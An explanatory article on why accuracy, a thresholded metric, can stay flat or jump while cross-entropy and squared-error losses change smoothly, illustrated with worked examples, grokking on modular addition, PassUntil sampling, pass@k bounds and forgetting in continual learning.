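# How thresholded accuracy metrics can hide continuous changes in loss during neural network training

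## How loss and accuracy are computed from the same outputs

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the network's many internal values, called weights, in small steps to bring those numbers closer to the right answers for a set of labelled examples. Two measures, loss and accuracy, are usually computed from the same outputs during training. The loss, which training lowers, is a continuous measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers, averaged over examples. Accuracy is the share of examples that count as correct under a yes-or-no rule. Any change in an output can change the loss, but accuracy changes only when an output crosses the threshold between counting as wrong and counting as right. A network can therefore improve for a long time while its accuracy stays constant, and accuracy can then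 rise steeply even though the outputs have kept changing at the same pace.

Researchers measure loss and accuracy on both the training set, which the network learns from, and the test set, which they hold back to check whether the learning carries over to new examples. They often repeat the measurements at checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. Much of the interest in how the resulting curves diverge comes from work on grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

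### From logits to a cost and an answer

Take a network that sorts inputs into C classes. For each input it produces one raw score per class, the logits. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

The results are positive and add up to one. Logits of (0.29, 0, 0), for instance, become probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

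Suppose the first of these three classes is correct. The one-hot target, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, is then (1, 0, 0). Two common measures of the gap between the target and the output are squared error and cross-entropy. Squared error adds up the squared differences, which gives 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. (Some authors halve the sum, which only rescales it.) Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, here −ln 0.4 = 0.92. This equals minus the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a stated answer. As the lecture notes *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) point out, the zeros in the target remove every other class from the cross-entropy formula. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't depend on how the network divides the remaining 0.6 between the two wrong classes. The loss is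 the average of the chosen measure over a set of examples.

Computing accuracy requires a single predicted class instead of three probabilities. The usual rule is argmax, which picks the class with the highest score. Here that is the first class, so the example counts as fully correct, even though its loss is 0.54 or 0.92.

The accuracy rule can be written using the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026), in *The Accuracy Well*, define accuracy as the share of examples whose correct class scores strictly higher than every other class, which is the share with a margin above zero. In the example, the margin is 0.1 in probabilities and 0.29 in logits. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, which is the same in both cases because softmax keeps the classes in the same order.

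A few more outputs for the same target show how loosely the two measurements hang together.

| Output | Answer by argmax | Squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | correct | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) | wrong | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) | wrong | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | correct | 0.015 | 0.11 |

The top two rows have the same cross-entropy, but one answer is marked correct and the other wrong. The third row is a wrong answer with a lower loss than the correct answer in the first row, by both measures. In the last row, the network has gone from a low-confidence correct answer to a high-confidence one, which removes most of the loss but does not increase accuracy.

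### Why training uses the loss

Even when accuracy is what people care about, gradient descent can't optimize it directly. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would respond to a very small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Grosse's undated lecture notes, *Training a Classifier*, apply this to the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Unless an example lies exactly on the boundary between two answers, a small enough change in a weight doesn't change the answer, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't move. On the boundary, the loss jumps and has no slope. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) describes the error on a training set as a piecewise constant function of the weights, which means it is flat within each region of weight values and jumps between regions.

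The 0-1 loss is also hard to minimise without gradients. Finding the rule with the fewest errors on a dataset is NP-hard even for linear rules, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Grosse mentions that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, can minimise the 0-1 loss directly, but far less efficiently than gradient descent minimises a smooth loss.

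Practitioners therefore train on a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot target. If the output is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the first class is correct, the gradient is (−0.6, 0.3, 0.3), and a step against it raises the first logit and lowers the other two. If the logits could be adjusted directly, a step of one tenth of that vector would raise the correct probability from 0.40 to 0.42 and reduce the loss from 0.92 to 0.86. Accuracy would not change, because the answer was already right before the step. The gradient approaches zero only as the correct probability approaches 1.

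The choice of surrogate loss also affects what the loss curve shows. Squared error on raw, unbounded outputs can penalize a right answer more than a wrong one. Grosse illustrates this with a yes-or-no task where the target is 1 and any output above 1/2 counts as "yes". With the halved form of squared error, an output of 0 is wrong and has a loss of 0.5, while an output of 9 is right by a wide margin and has a loss of 32. Squashing the output into the range from 0 to 1 fixes this, but squared error then hardly distinguishes a bad prediction from a terrible one. For a positive example, outputs of 0.01 and 0.00001 have almost the same loss. Cross-entropy gives them losses of 4.6 and 11.5, so a network that is badly wrong still gets a usable slope, and its loss curve shows progress even while every answer remains wrong.

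Another reason to prefer these losses is that, unlike accuracy under argmax, they also measure calibration, the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-entropy and squared error on probabilities as strictly proper, meaning that the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Suppose inputs belong to class A 60% of the time and to class B otherwise, with no way to tell which. A network that gives A a probability of 0.51, 0.60 or 0.99 will choose A each time and reach 60% accuracy in all three cases, but its expected cross-entropy will be 0.69, 0.67 and 1.85 respectively.

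### From one example to a dataset

Accuracy on a single example can only be 0 or 1. Averaging over a dataset smooths this out because the examples do not all cross the threshold at the same time. The amount of smoothing depends on how the margins are distributed.

Suppose that at some point in training the margins follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Accuracy is the fraction of margins above zero, which equals Φ(m/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table shows what happens as training raises m at a steady rate from −3s to 3s, with s fixed. The last column assumes that s is 1 and that there are two classes, so an example with margin u (in logits) has a cross-entropy of ln(1 + e^(−u)).

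| Mean margin m | Accuracy | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −3s | 0.1% | 3.08 |
| −2s | 2.3% | 2.18 |
| −s | 15.9% | 1.41 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.81 |
| +s | 84.1% | 0.41 |
| +2s | 97.7% | 0.18 |
| +3s | 99.9% | 0.08 |

Accuracy follows an S-shaped curve even though the margins move at the same rate throughout the run. The shape comes entirely from how many examples lie near zero at each point. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) states that the derivative of Φ is the bell curve, so the slope of accuracy at any moment is proportional to the height of the bell at the threshold. When m is zero, a further drift of a tenth of the spread s adds about 4 percentage points to accuracy. When m is −3s, the same drift adds about 0.05 of a percentage point.

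Over the first interval, from −3s to −2s, the loss drops by 0.9, nearly a third of its total fall, while accuracy gains about 2 points. Between −s and +s, the loss drops by 1.0, only slightly more over an interval twice as long, while accuracy gains 68 points. Someone who saw only the accuracy would conclude that most of the learning happened in the middle, even though the loss fell fastest at the start.

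An untrained network's accuracy seldom starts as low as 0.1%. In classification, the floor, or lowest accuracy seen in practice, is usually the chance level. This is the accuracy of random guessing, which equals one divided by the number of equally likely classes. If margins are normally distributed with standard deviation s, 10% accuracy on a ten-class task corresponds to a mean margin of −1.28s, and 1% on a hundred-class task to −2.33s. A network therefore starts further out on the flat part of the S-shaped accuracy curve when there are more classes.

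The normal assumption holds exactly in one idealised case. Berta and colleagues analyse a two-class problem with a linear classifier, in which the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, with opposite means and the same covariance. The margins are then normal, and the error rate is Φ(−m/s) in the notation above. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies m and s by that number, so m/s stays the same. Every answer, and therefore the accuracy, also stays the same, but the loss changes because the classifier's confidence changes. For example, when m/s = 1, accuracy is 84% at any such scale, but the mean cross-entropy is about 0.36 with the weights at the size that makes the probabilities calibrated and about 0.87 with weights five times as large.

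Real margins may not follow a single normal distribution. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) writes the accuracy on a mixed benchmark as a weighted average over its easy and hard parts. Suppose half the examples are easy and half are hard, with mean margins six spreads apart. As both groups' margins rise together, accuracy climbs to about 50%, stays there while the threshold lies between the two groups, and then climbs again, even though the margins never stop rising. The spread s can also change. If it shrinks during training, the same increase in m moves more examples across the threshold at once, and the S-shaped curve becomes steeper. The normal model shows that steady movement in the margins is enough to produce an S-shaped curve, but it cannot show that a particular curve arose that way.

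### What a given loss implies about accuracy

Whether the network classifies an example correctly limits the cross-entropy loss on that example. *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks* (Enaieh and Fercoq, 2026) derives the limit for wrong answers. If the network gets an example wrong, some other class has a logit at least as high as the correct class's, and therefore at least as high a probability. The two probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2, and the loss is at least −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69.

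When the model's answer is correct, the correct class has the highest of C probabilities that add up to 1. Its probability is therefore at least 1/C, so the loss is at most ln C, which is 1.10 with three classes, 2.30 with ten and 4.61 with a hundred.

With two classes, both limits equal ln 2, so the cross-entropy of a single example determines whether the answer was right. With more classes, either a correct or a wrong answer can produce a cross-entropy between the limits. The example output (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) falls in this range for three classes, so another output with the same cross-entropy could be wrong. Squared error on probabilities behaves similarly. It is at least 0.5 for a wrong answer and at most 1 − 1/C for a correct one, and the example's 0.54 lies between the two.

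Averaging over a dataset gives a one-sided guarantee. Each wrong answer contributes at least ln 2 to the total and each right answer contributes at least zero, hence

error rate ≤ mean loss / ln 2

A mean loss of 0.069 means the error rate is at most 10%, and a mean loss of 0.0069 means it is at most 1%. Above 0.69, the loss puts no limit on the error rate. A ten-class network that starts by giving every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30, so 70% of the possible fall in its loss happens before the loss begins to restrict accuracy. Any accuracy is possible in that range. For example, the network could get every answer wrong at a loss of 0.71, by giving the correct class a probability of 0.49 and another class 0.51, or get every answer right at a loss just under 2.30, by giving the correct class slightly more than 0.1 and every other class slightly less.

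Even where the bound applies, it can still allow most accuracy values. For example, two networks on a two-class task can both have a mean loss of about 0.68 but very different accuracies. One gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every example, so its loss is 0.67 and its accuracy is 100%. The other gives the correct class 0.99 on half the examples and 0.26 on the rest. Its loss is 0.68, the average of 0.01 and 1.35, and its accuracy is 50%. If a training run went from the second state to the first, accuracy would double while loss fell only from 0.68 to 0.67.

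A high mean loss puts almost no upper limit on accuracy. If the mean loss is above ln C, where C is the number of classes, at least one answer must be wrong, but the number of wrong answers is unknown because a single confident mistake can have an arbitrarily large loss. Suppose a network is right and nearly certain on 99% of examples, but gives the correct class a probability of 10⁻³⁰ on the remaining 1%. Each of those mistakes has a loss of about 69, so the mean loss is about 0.69 even though accuracy is 99%.

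If the largest loss in the training set is below ln 2, every training answer must be correct. An average loss below ln 2, such as 0.68, does not guarantee this. Enaieh and Fercoq therefore train their networks, which use maximum and addition in place of addition and multiplication, to minimize the largest loss instead of the mean.

The argument above takes the labels as given. Often the same input can carry different labels, and then even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes; its error rate is the Bayes error. *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (Yang, Eminyan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the Bayes error is at most t, with t below one half, the cross-entropy is at least ln(2 − 2t) times the error rate, plus a constant that depends on the task. As t goes to zero, the factor tends to ln 2, as in the simple argument. At t = 0.01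 it is 0.683 instead of 0.693, so a little label noise barely changes the factor. However, the noise does make the cross-entropy of a perfect model greater than zero.

The loss puts an upper bound on the error rate, so lowering it far enough must eventually lower the error, but of two networks, the one with the lower loss may still make more mistakes. In a two-class problem, for example, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on every example has a loss of 0.67 and makes no errors. A network that gives it 0.99 on 60% of examples and 0.26 on the others has a lower loss, 0.54, but an error rate of 40%. *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks* (2018) reports a close empirical relation between training and test cross-entropy, but notes that better cross-entropy in one of two networks does not provably mean a lower classification error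 at test, and that every method built on a surrogate loss shares this limitation.

### A smooth score and a reported jump

Zhao's monograph, published in July 2026, states the general principle as a proposition about thresholded metrics. Let s(C) be a latent score that underlies the reported result and improves smoothly with compute or scale C (here s and C no longer stand for the spread and the number of classes). For a threshold τ, let the benchmark report A(C) = 1 when s(C) ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. Then A(C) can look discontinuous even though s(C) is smooth, because if s is continuous and rises through τ at some point C₀, A(C) is 0 before C₀ and 1 from there on. Zhao attributes the discontinuity to the measurement, and "not necessarily" to the mechanism being measured.

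Suppose a network raises the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example, but some wrong class is still slightly more probable each time. Cross-entropy falls from 4.61 to 0.80, while accuracy is 0% both before and after. A further rise of a few hundredths in the correct probability would lower cross-entropy by perhaps 0.1, but could take accuracy from 0% to 100%.

That last step requires all the examples to cross together, and the proposition covers only one score and one threshold, not how often examples cross together. A later chapter of the same book extends it to many examples. There, the reported ability is the probability that a latent score exceeds the threshold, which is the margin picture with τ in place of zero. The abruptness depends on the spread of scores compared with how fast they rise. Suppose the average score grows by a fixed amount a each time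 the scale increases by a factor of e (about 2.7), as it does when the score is proportional to the logarithm of scale. For the reported ability to go from 2.3% to 97.7%, the average must move by four spreads. If the spread is a quarter of a, this takes a 2.7-fold increase in scale, and the change would look sudden on a plot with a few widely separated model sizes. If the spread equals a, the same change takes about a 55-fold increase and looks gradual.

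The same reasoning applies to latent scores other than classification margins. Examples include the scores behind a numerical prediction that counts as correct if its error is within some tolerance, a program that either compiles or does not, and exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token (a word or piece of a word) is correct. In each case, the proposition shows that a smooth score can produce a sudden result. It does not show whether the score was in fact smooth, and neither does the accuracy curve, because a score that jumps past the threshold produces the same zeros and ones as one that crosses it gradually.

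## Test accuracy that stays at its floor while the loss moves

In a grokking experiment, test accuracy often stays at its lowest level for thousands of epochs (passes through the training set) and then climbs to 100%. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) plots accuracy alongside loss for the same run.

### A modular-addition run plotted as accuracy and as loss

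The task is addition modulo a small prime, which is 23 in the paper's description of the set-up. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 22 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 23, so the right answer for 15 and 10 is 2. There are 23 possible answers and 529 possible pairs. Kumar and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs, leaving about 53 for testing. Their network has two layers of weights with 100 hidden units between them, and they used plain gradient descent to reduce the squared error between its 23 raw outputs and a one-hot target. They left out weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, because earlier explanations of grokking depended on it.

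Training accuracy reaches 100% after about 2,000 epochs, at a training loss of about 0.06. The training loss then keeps falling towards zero, since a correct answer still has some loss until the output matches the target exactly. Test accuracy stays flat until around 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, when the test loss first drops below 0.06. Kumar and colleagues argue that the two plots are therefore consistent, because if a loss of 0.06 goes with perfect classification on the training set, test accuracy should be high once the test loss is equally low.

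A short calculation supports this. A wrong answer has a squared error of at least 0.5, whether the outputs are raw or probabilities, so a mean loss of 0.06 allows at most 12% of answers to be wrong. This assumes that the loss sums the errors of all 23 outputs. If it averaged them instead, a network could get a loss of 0.042 by giving every answer a score of 1/23, and it would be odd for a network with perfect training accuracy to have a higher loss than that. However, 0.06 is not a threshold, since test accuracy could have been high at a somewhat larger loss.

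The first 2,000 epochs are harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues explain the flat test accuracy by saying that accuracy can't go below zero. In their account, the network's weights change in ways that make its test predictions worse while it memorizes the training pairs, but the test answers are already all wrong, so the damage appears only in the loss. This explanation requires the test loss to rise at first, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it does. It says that test loss decreases during memorization in this run, but the same paragraph describes the weight changes as counterproductive for the test set "as we see in terms of loss". "Decreases" is probably a slip, because the paper defines grokking in loss as including a test loss that does not fall at first, and in its main example, a polynomial regression task, the test loss rises before it falls.

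The paper attributes the early damage to what it calls lazy training, in which the network fits the data using its initial features before it learns better ones. The structure of the task suggests why this could push test accuracy below the chance level of 4.3%. For a fixed first number, each of the 23 answers occurs with exactly one second number, and the same is true with the roles reversed. If a pair is in the test set, its answer therefore never appears in training with the same first number or the same second number. A simple model that scored answers by how often they had appeared with each input number would rank the correct answer last on every test pair. A two-layer network can do more than this, but if its early fit is similar, it would be systematically wrong on the test set, and more so as it fitted the training set better.

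### Zero, chance and the size of the test set

Zero is the only strict lower limit on accuracy. A network stays at zero if it is systematically wrong, or if the task, such as writing a program, has so many possible answers that a guess almost never succeeds.

The usual floor in classification is chance level, which is 50% with two classes, 4.3% with 23 and 0.9% with 113. On a plot that runs from 0 to 100%, 0.9% is hard to tell from zero. Accuracy can also fall below chance, and if it does so reliably, the network has learned something. For example, a two-class network with 0% accuracy separates the classes perfectly but swaps their labels. Random fluctuation around chance can also hide a real improvement of a few points. With two classes and 100 test examples, a network that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%.

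The size of the test set creates a third floor, because a network with a low success rate may get no test examples right. A network with true success rate p gets none of N independent examples right with probability (1 − p)^N. For N = 100 and p = 3%, this is about 5%, so a score of 0 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% at the 95% confidence level. In general the limit is about 3/N, so lowering it to 0.03% takes 10,000 examples. On a test set of 53 modular-addition pairs, a network that guessed at random would get every answer wrong about 9% of the time, so a single score of zero isn't enough to tell whether a network is guessing or systematically wrong.

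The usual error bar, the square root of p(1 − p)/N with the observed rate as p, is exactly zero when there are no successes. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this does not establish that the true probability is zero.

A model can score zero on a problem that it sometimes solves. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,000 hard mathematics problems that the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. They then drew 1,280 new attempts per problem from the same model and found that it solves about 19.5% of these problems at least once in a fresh set of 128 attempts. A problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts on average has a 53% chance of producing no success in 128, so selecting problems with 0% accuracy includes many that the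 model can occasionally solve.

Stricter scoring makes zeros more common. Some benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, estimate the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 507 business tasks with 20 attempts each, notes that the standard estimate is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. With k = 10, a task completed in nine of 20 attempts scores zero, the same as a task never completed.

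### The loss of a uniform guess

When accuracy is at its floor, the loss can show whether the network is uninformed or confidently wrong. An uninformed network that gives each of C classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln C on every example, which is 0.69 with two classes, 3.14 with 23 and 4.73 with 113. A loss well above ln C means the network gives some correct answers much less probability than a uniform guess would. A loss below ln C means the network has learned something about the answers, even if it never ranks the right one first. For squared error summed over the outputs, as in the modular-addition run, the corresponding value is 1 − 1/C, or 0.96 with 23 classes.

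*The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four classes, where a uniform guess has a cross-entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. Two models both get an image wrong, which counts as one error for each. The first gives the correct class a probability of 0.48 and a wrong class 0.49, so its cross-entropy is 0.73, well below that of the uniform guess. The second gives the correct class 0.05 and a wrong class 0.70, so its cross-entropy is 3.00.

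In the earlier example, the probability of the correct class rose from 0.01 to 0.45 while every answer stayed wrong. With 100 classes, a uniform guess gives each class a probability of 0.01, and the table shows one way to get from there to 0.45. The probabilities of most wrong classes gradually fall toward zero, but one wrong class always keeps a slightly higher probability than the correct one.

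| Classes that share the probability | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0% |

By the last row, the network has eliminated 98 of the 99 wrong answers and 83% of its original loss.

Using ln C as a reference line assumes that the classes are equally common. If two classes are split 90/10, a network can reach a loss of 0.33 by learning those proportions, so the line should be at 0.33 instead of 0.69. A mean loss of ln C can also occur when the network isn't guessing uniformly, because the mean can combine very different examples. With 100 classes, a network that assigns the correct class a probability of 0.45 on half the examples and 0.00022 on the other half has a mean loss of 4.61, the same as a uniform guess. A histogram of the losses on individual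 examples would reveal the difference.

### Sampling until a success

For tasks such as writing a program, the loss on a reference answer is an imperfect substitute for a success rate, because many different programs can be correct. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measure the success rate itself, far more finely than an ordinary test does. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so its answers to the same question can vary, and it has some probability of answering each question correctly. Their method, PassUntil, generates and checks answers to a question until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and give up after about 100,000 attempts.

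A question with success rate p needs about r/p attempts, so the method spends most of its computation on hard questions, where an ordinary test would record only zeros. Hu and colleagues define resolution as the smallest difference in probability that an evaluation can detect, and describe PassUntil's resolution as theoretically infinite. In practice, the cap on attempts sets a new floor. A question with a success rate of one in 100,000 will produce no success in 100,000 attempts about 37% of the time.

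The estimate r/K is the rate that makes the observed result most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate), but it is too high on average. With r = 1 and a true rate of 1%, the average of 1/K is about 4.7%, because an occasional early success produces a very large estimate. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this bias. For r of 2 or more, (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased. The bias preserves the order of two success rates on average, so it matters more for the level of a curve than for whether the curve rises.

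Hu and colleagues trained two series of language models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Small models had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. The researchers fitted curves to the results from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of the largest models. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the prediction for the first series was 5.987% and the actual score was 5.990%, a relative error of 0.05%. The other three predictions had relative errors of 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%. In two of the four cases, the largest model succeeded on only about 0.3% of attempts, so a test with one attempt at each of 100 questions would usually give it a score of zero.

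Some questions were so hard that the small models produced too few successes to fit a curve. For these, Hu and colleagues predicted the large model's loss on the reference answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relationship they had measured on easier questions. They stress that the loss alone could not have predicted the success rate, because a loss of 1.0, for example, does not correspond to any particular success rate until someone has measured both.

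Some curves remained hard to predict even with finer measurement. On five of eight tasks that require a model to follow unusual patterns in its prompt, success rates rose smoothly but faster than the fitted law allowed. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models still had no successes after 100,000 attempts. PassUntil requires a task on which random guessing scores zero. On a four-option question, a guess succeeds 25% of the time, which can hide a small improvement. Hu and colleagues removed film titles that are common words from one task because a model might produce them by accident. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) adds that the approach needs a lot of computation and answers that can be verified.

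The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists PassUntil among several ways to predict abilities that appear suddenly with scale. In later work on low success rates, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues predict pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, from far fewer than k attempts per problem. They assume that success rates across problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and they direct more attempts to the hardest problems. Their predictions were closer to results from 10,000 attempts per problem than those of earlier methods.

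Such predictions depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the results of n attempts per problem generally don't determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited problems. Suppose 30% of problems have no success in 16 attempts. Practically all of them will be solved within 1,000 attempts if all the problems are equally hard, but none of them will be if that 30% is impossible and the rest are easy. The full distribution of success counts narrows the range of possible pass@k values, but the range can stay wide. Using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem, Singh and Singh found that 16 attempts left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of between 1.5 and more than 2,600, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts, the remaining uncertainty on two sets of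 mathematics results was only about 3%, although this calculation leaves out the noise from a limited number of problems. A forecast from few attempts may still be accurate, but it relies on an assumption about the hardest problems that can't be tested with those attempts.

### Old classes that drop to zero

Accuracy can also fall to its floor while continuous measures are still changing. This happens in continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and tends to lose its ability on the earlier ones. In a June 2026 study, Anwar and colleagues examined this on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They divided the classes into five tasks of 20 and trained an image network for 50 epochs on each. They also kept a buffer of 2,000 old examples and continued to train the network on them, a standard technique called experience replay.

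When the second task began, average accuracy on the first 20 classes dropped to near zero within a few epochs. Near the boundaries between tasks, accuracy on a class sometimes changed by more than 35 percentage points from one epoch to the next. Two continuous measures, the confusion margin and the true-label rank, fell gradually over many epochs. The confusion margin is 1 plus the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability given to any class. The true-label rank is 1 when the correct class ranks first and 0 when it ranks last.

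These measures also varied among classes with the same accuracy. In 31 observations with a class accuracy of 0%, the middle half of the confusion margins ran from 0.32 to 0.50. Anwar and colleagues interpret this spread as different degrees of forgetting, but their other results suggest a more limited reading. In the same observations, the average probability of the correct class was almost always close to zero, with the middle half between 0.00 and 0.01. Most of the variation in the margin must therefore come from the highest probability, which the network assigned to a wrong class. A larger margin may only mean that this probability was lower.

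The true-label rank is better evidence that some knowledge remains. Its median was 0.65, which puts the correct class at about 36th out of 100, whereas a random order would average 0.5. Part of that advantage could come from classes in later tasks, which the network may rank low because it has not yet been trained on them.

Continuous measures can also have floors. One of the six in the study, normalized KL, is a rescaled cross-entropy with the loss capped at ln C. When accuracy was 0%, normalized KL was also almost constant, with the middle half of its values between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cap makes such a narrow range likely. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the ordinary cross-entropy doubles from 4.61 to 9.21, but normalized KL stays at zero.

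Anwar and colleagues then tested whether the continuous measures were useful during training. They chose which old classes to replay more often according to the recent trend in a measure, and repeated each experiment three times. With trends calculated over three epochs, the accuracy trend led to a final accuracy of 34.8%, below the 36.3% reached by replaying all old examples equally. The trends in the ordinary loss and in a logarithmic version of the true-label rank both led to 41.1%. The accuracy trend needed about 15 epochs of history to reach 40.3%. Accuracy on a single class moves in steps as examples cross the threshold, so its slope over a few epochs is mostly noise.

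The ordinary loss did as well here as the new measures, so the benefit came from using a continuous signal, regardless of which one. The result was less clear on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset of 200 classes split into ten tasks, where trends were measured over ten epochs. Forgetting, the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, fell from 55.0 points with equal replay to 47.3 with the logarithmic rank, 46.2 with the loss and 49.1 with accuracy. The loss result varied by 3.5 points between runs, and final accuracy was about 24% with all four methods.

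## Correct answers that still carry loss

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its training accuracy stays at 100%, but its loss is still above zero and training keeps lowering it. On the test set, the loss can rise for many epochs while accuracy holds steady or improves. Both effects come in large part from changes in the size of the logits, which affect the loss but not which class ranks first.

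### Why training continues at 100% accuracy

Perfect accuracy requires only that the correct class ranks first, but cross-entropy reaches zero only when the correct class has a probability of 1, as Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues point out in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020). Softmax never produces a probability of exactly 1, because the exponential of every wrong logit is positive. With three classes and logits of (z, 0, 0), increasing z from 2 to 5 to 10 raises the correct probability from 0.79 to 0.987 to 0.99991. The gradient on the correct logit shrinks from −0.21 to −0.013 to −0.00009 without reaching zero. Squared error on raw outputs can reach zero, because a network can match a target of 1 exactly with finite weights.

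An informal argument about grokking relies on the fact that correct answers can still carry loss. If a network memorized its training examples so well that it gave every correct answer a probability of about 1, the gradient would be about zero and the network would stop changing. But in a grokking run the network later generalizes, so memorization must have left the probabilities short of 1. Perhaps they reached only 0.95, because only one training example reinforces each memorized answer. A general solution could then raise them to 0.99, reducing the loss on those examples from about 0.05 to 0.01, even though the network already answered them all correctly.

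Weight decay is a caveat to this argument because it shrinks the weights even when the gradient of the loss is zero, and most grokking experiments use it. Many of these experiments also use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each gradient by a running average of its size. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that Adam's steps stay close to full size until the gradients shrink to about ε, a small constant in the formula that is 10⁻⁸ by default. A network that gives its correct answers a probability of 0.99999 can therefore still change quickly. Without weight decay, continued change implies probabilities below 1, but they need not be as low as 0.95.

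### Better features or larger logits

At 100% training accuracy, a network can reduce its loss by learning better features, which move examples close to the threshold away from it. This can change its answers on unseen inputs. The network can also reduce its loss by scaling up all its logits by the same factor, which changes no answers, even on the test set. For example, doubling the logits (2, 0, 0) to (4, 0, 0) reduces the cross-entropy from 0.24 to 0.04.

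*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of change naïve loss minimization. It is a step in the weights that lowers the training loss and multiplies the logits for every possible input by the same factor c > 1. In many networks, enlarging the weights can scale the logits this way. If a network has L layers, no bias terms and ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero), multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by c^L. With three layers, a 10% increase in the weights multiplies the logits by about 1.33. In networks with bias terms, enlarging the last layer usually has the same effect.

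Prieto and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the updates in small networks, where a value of 1 means identical directions. After training accuracy reached 100%, the similarity rose as high as 0.9 in the output layers, so the updates to those layers were mostly making the logits larger.

### Fast growth and slow rotation

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem about how the two changes proceed together in linear classifiers. The theorem concerns a two-class task that is linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector w classifies every training example correctly. No finite w minimizes the cross-entropy on such data, because lengthening a correct w always lowers the loss.

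When the margin u is large, the cross-entropy ln(1 + e^(−u)) and the size of its slope are both close to e^(−u). The margin therefore grows at a rate proportional to e^(−u). After t steps, u ≈ ln t, up to a constant, so the loss falls roughly as 1/t.

The full result is

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates and w comes to point in the direction of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the largest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. Gradient descent finds it because the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient. An example whose margin is 5 lower than another's has about 150 times the influence.

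The rotation towards ŵ is very slow. The remaining gap in the margin, measured relative to the length of w, shrinks as 1/ln t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of 1,000 while the gap only halves. Almost all of the fall in loss comes from w growing longer, but only the rotation can change an answer on a new input.

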